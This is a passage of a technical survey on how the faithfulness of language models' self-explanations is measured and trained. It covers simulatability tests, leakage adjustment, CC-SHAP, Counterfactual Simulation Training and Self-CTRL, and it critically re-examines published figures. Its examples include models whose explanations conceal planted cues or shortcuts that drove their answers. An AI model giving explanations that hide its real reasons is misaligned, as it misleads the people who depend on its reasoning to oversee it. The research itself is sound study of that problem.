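The human-style reason produces no gain because it describes the comparison the simulator already assumed. Naming the cue produces a gain of 40 percentage points, but it also causes one new mistake. The simulator gets the dinner pair wrong because it treats the cue as the model's only reason for "contradiction".

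The result depends heavily on which related inputs the test uses. If it had used only the first two rows, naming the cue would have lowered accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, so the unfaithful explanation would have scored higher than the faithful one.

### Explanations that give away the answer

A simpler version of the test uses only the original input. The simulator tries to predict the model's answer, first from the input alone and then with the explanation added. Label leakage inflates this score, because the simulator can infer from the wording of the human-style reason that the model answered "contradiction", whatever led the model to that answer. A model could get a perfect score by writing "the answer is contradiction" as its whole explanation.

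Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They first have the simulator predict the model's output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two results:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}\{s(x_i,\hat e_i)=\hat y_i\}-\mathbb{1}\{s(x_i)=\hat y_i\}\Big) \qquad \text{LAS}=\frac{\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

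ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the model's output for input x<sub>i</sub>, ê<sub>i</sub> is its explanation, and s is the simulator's prediction from what is in the brackets. k<sub>i</sub> is 1 if ê<sub>i</sub> leaks and 0 otherwise, and n<sub>k</sub> is the number of examples in group k.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and the simulator is right 70 per cent of the time from the input alone in both groups. With the explanations, its accuracy rises to 95 per cent in the leaking group and falls to 60 per cent in the other. The unadjusted gain is 18 points because the leaking group is four times as large. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight and comes to (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5 points, so writing more explanations that leak does not by itself raise it.

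Hase, Zhang and colleagues tested models on CoS-E and e-SNLI, and explanations from one of their methods scored about as well as human ones. But the adjustment for leakage becomes unstable when nearly all explanations leak. About 97 per cent of e-SNLI's human explanations do, so the roughly 30 in every 1,000 that don't leak determine half of the score.

### Predicting answers to other inputs

Testing on a different input removes the most direct form of leakage, because the simulator no longer has to predict the answer that the explanation gives away. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for large language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and called it counterfactual simulatability. In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model would also answer that penguins can fly. If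 it answers that they can't, the explanation misled the reader about the model.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured an explanation's precision, how often the model's answers match what the simulator infers from it, and its generality, the variety of follow-up questions it lets the simulator answer. Explanations from GPT-4 and other models had low precision, and those that people found more plausible were no more precise. But the simulators were tested only with explanations, so the results do not show how well a simulator would have done without one.

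Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also object that some follow-up questions depend on facts the explanation does not cover. In one case, a model had compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the follow-up question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the simulator needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

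Their own test includes the baseline and takes most of its follow-ups from real data. They used six tables of records, including ones on heart patients, employees and people in the 1994 US census, and turned each record into a short description. The model under test predicts, for example, whether a patient has heart disease. The follow-up is another record from the same table that differs in one or two features. A seventh dataset contains generated dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. In all, they used 7,000 pairs, 18 models under test and five simulators.

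Since a simulator that is already accurate has little room to improve, they divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. This is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, a normalised gain of about 35 per cent. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. The gain for Claude Opus 4.5 was 28.4 per cent, so beyond a modest level of ability, a more capable model's explanations were not more helpful by this measure.

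The average score across all the models was 42.8 per cent on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0 per cent on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent. In one dilemma, the car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, explaining that a car should not actively swerve into pedestrians. When the genders were swapped, both chose to swerve.

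Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases for the ten models they list. The definition does not require the simulators to have been right before reading the explanation, so these rates are an upper limit on how often an explanation misled all five.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. To estimate how many, the researchers sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated the score of a simulator that always predicted the most likely answer. It would reach a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35 per cent for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

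### Large gains for models, small gains for people

All five simulators in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a dataset that requires combining several facts. Three language models answered and explained the questions, and also wrote follow-ups to them. Hong and Roth added four further types of follow-up, based on ideas from pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning:

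- Changing a presupposition. The question of whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins becomes whether they could if someone had modified them to the right size, shape and weight.
- Replacing a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
- Changing the strength of a word, such as "all birds" to "some birds".
- Adding background facts to the question.

The 28 human participants, all students, predicted GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent without explanations to 63.4 per cent with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. By contrast, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy as a simulator by about 31 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1's by about 15.

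Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The participants had to choose yes or no every time, while the two models could decline to guess. Hong and Roth counted a refusal as a wrong answer. The table gives percentages for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and the follow-ups it wrote.

| Simulator | Guessed | Correct, out of all | Correct, out of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, without explanation | 56.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
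| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with explanation | 91.4 | 80.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1, without explanation | 76.8 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1, with explanation | 91.9 | 80.9 | 88.1 |

The explanations mainly made the simulators more willing to guess. If GPT-4.1 had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, the explanations would have raised its accuracy from about 78 to 85 per cent, a gain of 7 points instead of 15. If it had instead answered those cases as accurately as the ones where it chose to guess, the gain would have been 2 points, the same as the overall gain for people.

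The type of follow-up also matters. Participants did best when the follow-up changed the strength of a word (82 per cent without explanations and 84 with them) and worst when it changed a presupposition (36 per cent without and 40 with). The model's answer changed in about 53 per cent of the presupposition follow-ups and 40 per cent of the word-strength ones. A person who always predicts that the model will repeat its first answer would therefore score about 47 per cent on presupposition and 60 on word strength, without understanding anything about the model.

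The participants' comments suggest that explanations help when they state the criterion that the follow-up depends on. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not discuss, participants were often unsure what to predict. A persuasive detail could also lead them to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant reasoned that, because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be dangerous.

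Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models, which overstates their results for people. With explanations, participants made only two more correct predictions per hundred, and accuracy fell slightly on one of the seven sets of follow-ups. Hong and Roth report no significance test. Participants also made their predictions without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model.

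Language models are a doubtful substitute for people in these prediction tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions agreed with the participants' only about 60 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers.

### Stronger and weaker simulators

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. These gains are 34 and 23 per cent of the possible improvement, so normalising narrows the difference but does not remove it. The comparison is not exact, because the Gemini figure is based on about 20,000 predictions and the Qwen figure on about 122,000. Still, a score for "the faithfulness of GPT-5.2's explanations" depends partly on which simulator reads them.

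Some of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the simulators. When a model's answer stayed the same on the follow-up, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 per cent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 per cent with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.2 to 11.8 per cent. Simulators seem to treat a difference between two records as important because the test draws attention to it. Any text that makes the original answer look well founded could reduce this bias, even if it does not describe the model's reasons.

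### Knowledge of the task or of the model

An explanation can improve a simulator's predictions by providing information about the task. If an explanation of a heart-disease prediction describes which symptoms are serious, a simulator with little medical knowledge will get better at predicting any competent model's answers. To separate this effect from the effect of information about the particular model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain in per cent for the three best models in each family.

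| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped simulators predict its answers better than another model's explanation did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main risk, while Sonnet 4.5 stressed that her job and salary were low for her age and education. When the follow-up gave her a longer time at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet 4.5 did not. All five simulators predicted each model correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other's.

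Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the difference could come from a model drawing on its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason at length before answering, also showed a small advantage.

In the same table, another model's explanation provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain. That part of the gain may still come from faithful explanations, since models trained on similar text may weigh symptoms or salaries in similar ways, and an explanation of one would then describe the others too. But the experiment can't distinguish shared reasons from general knowledge of the task. Only the remaining 5 to 12 per cent of the gain is evidence that an explanation describes this model in particular, rather than the full third reported in the headline figures. A developer who used the whole gain as a training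 reward would also be rewarding whatever produces the part that another model's explanation can provide.

The problem is clearer in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which compares models' own explanations with attributions turned into sentences. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or answered "NA" if the passage did not contain the answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, in 1,204 cases. For the attributions, an attribution method found the sentence or word that most affected the original answer, and a template put it into words, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the gain in prediction accuracy in percentage points, counting a prediction as correct only if it exactly matches the model's answer.

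| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-written, after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Self-written, step by step before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Hong and Roth conclude that an explanation's format and the amount of text it selects affect how well it supports prediction. However, their prompts did not include the passage, so without an explanation the simulator, GPT-5 mini, had to predict a model's answer about a text it could not see. An explanation that quotes or summarises the passage therefore helps by supplying the text, which would explain why a whole sentence is much more useful than one word. Even a randomly chosen sentence improved prediction by 4.5 points for Llama.

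They also gave GPT-5 mini one model's step-by-step reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. In predicting Llama's answers, Llama's own reasoning produced a gain of 24.0 points, Qwen's 22.8 and Mistral's 19.0. Across all three models, another model's reasoning produced 79 to 98 per cent of the gain from the model's own reasoning. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

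The sentence result also depends on the simulator. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5 mini, the gain from Llama's most important sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9. A template that gave the most important sentence and word together produced gains of 8 to 9 points, but GPT-4o mini's rewrite of the same evidence produced only about 2. The rewrites averaged about 31 words and the template about 45, so the rewrites may have dropped parts of the passage that the simulator needed.

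The three studies had different results on whether step-by-step reasoning is more useful than an explanation written for the reader. The reasoning was far more useful for the Wikipedia questions and made little difference on StrategyQA. In a separate comparison of Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found it less useful. Their reasoning traces averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, and the useful part may be hard to find in traces that long. The step-by-step explanations of the Wikipedia answers averaged only about 33 words and contained facts that the simulator needed. On StrategyQA, the simulators could rely on their own general knowledge.

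### Faithful explanations that do not help

A faithful explanation can also score zero when the simulator already predicts the model well without it. On StrategyQA follow-ups with added background facts, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 82.2 per cent of the time without explanations and 83.2 per cent with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. This small gain does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful. If a model does compare the two scenes in the sleeping-family pair, its explanation will give a competent simulator no new information.

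The test also penalises explanations that a choice was arbitrary. In one driving dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had chosen the first option arbitrarily, only because the instructions required a choice. That may be accurate, but it doesn't help the simulator predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't judge such an explanation. They suggest asking the model the same question many times and having the simulator predict how often it gives each answer. The simulator could then use the explanation to predict an even split, which would be correct if the explanation was true.

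## How far the tests can be trusted

Nobody can observe a model's true reasons, so a faithfulness test may measure something else without anyone noticing.

### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that all the existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the process behind a prediction, but the tests only compare what a model writes before and after a change to the input or the written reasoning. A model could pass even if separate parts of its network produced the answer and the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

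They compare such a test to a police officer questioning a suspect. If the story holds together, the officer may not have asked the right question yet, so a pass is always provisional. They would prefer something closer to a lie detector, which for a language model would mean examining its weights and internal circuits. They admit that even then, it is unclear how much the parameters behind the answer can differ from those behind the explanation before the explanation counts as unfaithful.

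This objection weakens the evidence from passed tests more than the evidence from failed ones. The model that answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" could pass a word-insertion test just by copying the word into its explanation. But GPT-4o's answers to Matton and colleagues' question did depend on the men's wealth, so an explanation that omits wealth is incomplete, whatever happens inside the network.

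### Comparing attributions

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It uses Shapley values and scores each example separately. Wiegreffe and colleagues had a similar idea, but they used gradients and had to retrain the model.

The Shapley value of an input token is the average change in the model's output when the token joins a subset of the other tokens:

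$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[\text{val}(S\cup\{j\}) - \text{val}(S)\big]$$

Here N is the number of input tokens, and val(S) is the probability of the output token when every input token outside S is masked. An input of 30 tokens has more than a billion subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from 61 randomly chosen subsets.

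They first calculate these values for the answer and divide each by the sum of their absolute sizes, which gives token j a share a<sub>j</sub> between −1 and 1. They then do the same for every token of the explanation and average the results, which gives a second share, e<sub>j</sub>. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

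The score is 1 when each part of the input contributes in the same proportion to the answer and to the explanation. The made-up figures below show how the score could distinguish between two models that both write that the family cannot be playing in the tide and sleeping at the same time.

| Output | "sleeping" | "playing" | "tide" | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, both models | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | – |
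| Answer, model relying on "sleeping" | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.70 |
| Answer, model comparing the scenes | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

The same objection applies to CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank concede also measures self-consistency. They describe it as a step closer to the model's inner workings, but the step is small because Shapley values come from masking inputs and recording output probabilities. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every masked input get the same score, even if they work differently inside.

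The measure also doesn't account for what the explanation claims. A model has to draw heavily on the word "sleeping" to write "The word 'sleeping' had no influence on this answer". If the answer came from that word, this false statement could score as high as a true one. A faithful explanation can also lose points, because a model needs the word "family" to write a sentence about the family, even if that word did not affect the answer.

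### How far the tests agree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and seven earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. Four of the tests, by Lanham and colleagues, alter the reasoning a model wrote before its answer by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with dots or rewording it. The first three alterations should change the answer if the model relied on its reasoning, but rewording should not.

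On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1 per cent, when the prompt suggested a wrong answer, to 65 per cent, when the researchers inserted random words. GPT-2's explanations all passed the rewording test and all failed the other three tests of written reasoning, because GPT-2 hardly ever changes its answer. An unchanged answer counts as faithful in the rewording test but unfaithful in the others.

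Tests can have different pass rates without contradicting each other, since a model's reasoning might omit a hint and still determine the answer. A better way to compare two tests is to check whether they pick out the same explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP agrees most often with the word-insertion test, but on e-SNLI the correlation between them ranged from −0.06 to 0.12 across the 11 models. With 100 examples, chance often produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction. The highest correlation between the two tests on any task was 0.42.

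### Two metrics and one threshold

The two metrics that Dhaini and colleagues used to select explanations for prompts gave conflicting verdicts on 50.4 per cent of them. One comes from LExT, a framework by Shailya and colleagues, and averages three scores between 0 and 1:

- The model writes at least five questions based on its explanation, then judges whether the explanation answers them. The score is the share that it does.
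- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. The score is 1 if the model changes its answer after reading the new version, and 0 otherwise.
- The model names the five words that mattered most, and the researchers delete them. If it does not then report that it lacks information, the score is 0. Otherwise, they delete the words one at a time, and the score is the share of deletions after which it reports this.

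The other metric, adapted from work by Madsen and colleagues, gives only a yes or no. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer. In a new session, the model answers the original question given the edited explanation. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model now gives the answer the edited one supports. This test is nearly the same as the second part of LExT, so it is surprising that the two metrics conflict so much.

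To compare the two, Dhaini and colleagues labelled an explanation faithful if its LExT score reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. This cutoff passes roughly the same share of explanations however good or bad the whole set is. If LExT passes a quarter of the explanations and the other metric passes half, they must conflict on at least a quarter, even if they rank the explanations in the same order. Two unrelated metrics with those pass rates would conflict on half.

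In the published counts, the metrics conflicted on 2,725 of 5,396 explanations across all models and datasets. Of these conflicts, 1,331 (49 per cent) were unavoidable because the metrics passed different numbers of explanations in each case. The remaining 1,394 cover about a quarter of all the explanations. So the metrics do disagree about which explanations are faithful, but the total number of conflicts is roughly twice the number that the pass rates cannot explain.

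The "top quartile" also often contained much more than a quarter of the explanations. For Mistral 7B on arithmetic problems, 158 of 250 explanations passed LExT and failed the other metric, so at least 63 per cent were in the top group. Many explanations probably had the same score, and all those tied at the threshold passed.

A more basic problem with the yes-or-no metric is that it shows that a model can follow an edited explanation, but not that the original explanation had anything to do with the original answer. The model that relies on "sleeping" could read an edited text saying that the family is asleep in the tide, switch to "entailment" and pass. A model could also fail for a good reason. If someone edits the working of a sum to reach a wrong total, and the model recalculates and gives the right answer, the metric marks its explanation as unfaithful.

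Siegel and colleagues distinguish ordinary, or "explanatory", faithfulness from causal faithfulness, which also requires the prediction to depend on the generated text. Dhaini and colleagues call the metric a "causal test", but their models wrote these explanations after answering, so the text cannot have caused the answer. They also acknowledge that neither metric directly reveals a model's hidden reasoning, and recommend treating disagreement between metrics as measurement uncertainty.

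Similar evidence comes from training. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that optimising a model for one of the metrics it calls contextual did not always improve the model's scores on the others.

### Grading the tests on edited models

Researchers can grade a test if they have pairs of explanations and know which one in each pair is more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a measure for this called diagnosticity, which is the probability that a metric rates the more faithful explanation higher. The paper dealt with attributions, where random scores can serve as the unfaithful explanation, but random text would not make a sensible free-text explanation.

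Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead changed what the model takes to be true. One version of a model receives the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. If Z is a set of such pairs, with u faithful to the model under test and v unfaithful, the diagnosticity of a metric F is

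$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbb{1}\{F(u) > F(v)\}$$

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations to fit them. They used Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that combine several facts. The table shows each metric's average over the eight pairs of model and task. A metric that gave random scores would get 0.50.

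| Metric | Average | Range | Average without analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.56 | 0.32–0.94 | 0.54 |
| Rewording the reasoning | 0.55 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55 | 0.35–0.90 | 0.52 |
| Inserting a mistake | 0.51 | 0.41–0.60 | 0.48 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.49 | 0.27–0.82 | 0.46 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.46 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.48 |
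| Simulatability on the original input | 0.02 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.02 |
| Inserting random words in the input | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rewording test is the most dependable. It scored above 0.50 all eight times, five of them significantly, though never by much. The test that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 for Qwen on fact-checking but 0.28 for Gemma on the same task, which means that for Gemma it usually ranked the unfaithful explanation higher.

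The two scores near zero reflect the benchmark more than the metrics, because the formula counts a tie as a miss and these metrics often give tied verdicts. For example, both explanations of the Rihanna answer imply "no", so a simulator will predict "no" from either. Likewise, a random word inserted in the question is unlikely to appear in either explanation, because both were written in advance. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score only 0.25, because half the pairs would tie. Simulatability on new questions might do better, since the two explanations imply different answers about whether Rihanna works in a court.

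The benchmark also depends on the edits having worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the false facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. CC-SHAP's two highest scores, 0.94 and 0.90, are both for Gemma on analogies. Without the analogy task, CC-SHAP scores lower than rewording.

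Even a successful check does not establish the model's reasons. A model whose input says that Rihanna is a researcher will assign a high probability to a sentence repeating this, whether or not it used the fact to answer. Researchers can be more certain of at least one reason if they train a model on a planted cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did with images, because they can then confirm that adding the cue switches the prediction.

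### What a single score supports

A score describes how one model did on one test with one set of inputs. Llama 2 7B's 65 per cent on e-SNLI means that in 65 of 100 pairs, the researchers found no inserted word that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. It does not mean that the model is more faithful than one that scored 50 on another test. Two models can be compared only on the same test and inputs, and a different test may reverse their ranking.

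Failing a test supports a more specific conclusion than passing it. If changing a patient's age reliably changes a model's diagnosis but the explanation never mentions age, a doctor can conclude that the explanation omits something that affected the diagnosis. If the explanation passes, the doctor knows only that this test found no omission.

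## Training models to give more faithful explanations

A human explanation gives a reason for the label, so training a model to imitate it does not reward the model for reporting what determined its own answer. Several recent methods instead take the training signal from the model's behaviour. They change an input, check whether the answer changes, and favour explanations that fit the result.

### Training on the word that mattered

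Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found the most influential word in each input by experiment and trained the model to name it. They used two sizes of Tulu-2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, on sentiment analysis, SNLI and news topics. The influence of a word w on the predicted label ŷ is the probability the label loses when the word is blanked out:

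$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Each explanation is based on the highest-scoring word and takes one of three styles. For "I hate waking up early", the attribution style names "hate", the redaction style repeats the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the counterfactual style gives "I love waking up early". An explanation counts as faithful if editing the input accordingly changes the model's prediction.

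Doi and colleagues call these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has truly faithful ones to train on, and these are only more likely to pass the test. On sentiment analysis, 34 per cent of the attributions constructed for the smaller model passed, compared with 12 per cent of those it wrote itself. An attribution can fail even if the method picked the right word, because another word may support the same prediction.

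Training on 50,000 constructed explanations, each involving one word, raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training on correct labels instead mostly made little difference or lowered the pass rate. The table gives pass rates in per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model on sentiment analysis.

| Style | One word, before | One word, after | Any number, before | Any number, after |
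|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0 | 25.5 | 23.4 | 43.5 |
| Redaction | 11.0 | 20.4 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Counterfactual | 30.3 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 49.7 |

The one-word results are the fairer comparison, because a model that may list any number of words can pass by listing most of the input. Doi and colleagues fixed the number of words in their main tests for this reason.

They also report that training in one style improved the others, and that for one style the gains carried over to tasks left out of training. The transfer between styles is not very surprising, because all three are built from the same influential word, and a model that has learned to find that word can name it, blank it out or replace it. None of the three styles gives a reason in a sentence, so the results provide little evidence about free-text explanations.

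### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They used its counterfactual simulatability as the reward. Their main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and every question had two options. The method has five steps:

1. Pair each question with a counterfactual one. In the planted-cue version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the counterfactual question leaves it out. In the general version, a language model writes a closely related question.
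2. Run the model on both questions. It normally writes one sample of reasoning for a question with a cue and 16 for a question in the general version.
3. Show a simulator the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and have it predict the model's answer to the counterfactual question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. A second simulator predicts without seeing the reasoning.
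4. If no sample is faithful, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. When a cue has changed the answer, the rewrite first argues for the answer the model gives without the cue, then says that it is switching because of the cue.
5. Train the model to produce the faithful reasoning and avoid the unfaithful reasoning, then repeat from the second step for up to six rounds.

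The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R \log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

where r<sup>+</sup> and r<sup>−</sup> are the faithful and unfaithful reasoning for question x, and y<sup>+</sup> and y<sup>−</sup> are the answers that go with them. The first term falls as the faithful text becomes more probable, and the second falls as the unfaithful text becomes less probable. λ is 0.4, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction by the simulator.

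In one physics question, the model has to say how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun's mass doubled. A fake comment marks the wrong option, "four times as much", as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply stated that this option was correct. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, remarked that the comment "seems wrong physically", and chose the marked option anyway. A reader can now tell from the explanation what the model would say without the comment.

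Training may have changed how the model reaches its answer as well as what it reports. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the trained model may work out its own answer and then defer to the comment, which the original model may never have done. If so, the reasoning is faithful to the trained model but does not reveal how the original model decided. Hase and Potts mix in the model's answers to the counterfactual questions to keep its behaviour stable, but the process behind those answers could still change.

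The weight R has a similar side effect. Reasoning can usually help the simulator only when the cue has changed the answer, so giving these cases more weight also teaches the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts set R to 5 because this kept the cues' influence roughly constant in large models.

### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

For planted cues, Hase and Potts measure how well the simulator detects that a cue changed the answer. Their score, the G-mean, is

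$$\sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}$$

A simulator that always or never reports an influence scores 0. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets: SNLI, two sets of ethical questions and a set of legal ones. The simulator without access to the reasoning hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning and not from more predictable answers. On SNLI, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with a false positive rate below 3 per cent. (These rates imply a rise in G-mean of more than 55 points, so they may not come from the same runs as the averages.)

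The improvement also extended to new cues and subjects. After training on general knowledge questions with cues, a smaller model's score on medical exam questions rose from 25 to 72. Describing the test to Qwen3-235B in a prompt raised its score by only 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

But training hardly helped with cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 on cues in favour of an option but only from 53 to 57 on cues against one, even though the model fitted its training examples of both kinds.

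On general counterfactuals, the gains were much smaller. The simulator's accuracy on SNLI rose by about two points. A better measure of the reasoning is how much it improves the simulator's accuracy. This improvement grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on questions about justice. On the other ethical dataset and the legal one, accuracy rose because the answers themselves became easier to predict, while on general knowledge questions it fell slightly. Models trained on one kind of counterfactual did no better on the other.

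An example from SNLI shows an improvement and why it is hard to interpret. The premise is that a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the hypothesis is that he is hiking. The model's answer was that the hypothesis does not follow, and its explanation was that he might be on a street. The simulator therefore predicted a different answer when the premise put him on a mountain trail, but the model gave the same one. After training, the model's explanation was that he might just be standing there, and the simulator predicted its answer correctly. Hase and Potts call the original explanation unfaithful because the location did not decide the answer. But the possibility that he was on a street and the possibility that he was just standing there could each have been enough for the model to give that answer, in which case the first explanation was incomplete rather than false.

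Another of their experiments suggests why general counterfactuals are harder. They put the cue in the counterfactual question instead of the original, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. The model could only guess which cue to discuss, and when it guessed wrong, its reasoning did not help the simulator. A related question can likewise differ from the original in ways the model has no reason to mention.

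### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

When a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, training can make them consistent by changing either one. Suppose the explanation describes comparing the two scenes, but the model answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "sleeping". Training could change the explanation to name the word, but the model would still use the shortcut. Training the model to base its answers on the scenes would remove the shortcut.

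Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, made this choice explicit. Their explanations are general rules about how the model handles a class of requests. The model writes a rule e in response to a question q, and separately writes a response y to a request x, without seeing either text while writing the other. A consistency score φ measures how well the rule fits the response, and training follows the gradient

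$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lambda \nabla \log p(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) \nabla \log p(e \mid q)\big)\, \phi(e, y)\Big]$$

If λ is 0, training updates only the explanations. If λ is 1, it updates only the behaviour, and at 0.5 it updates both.

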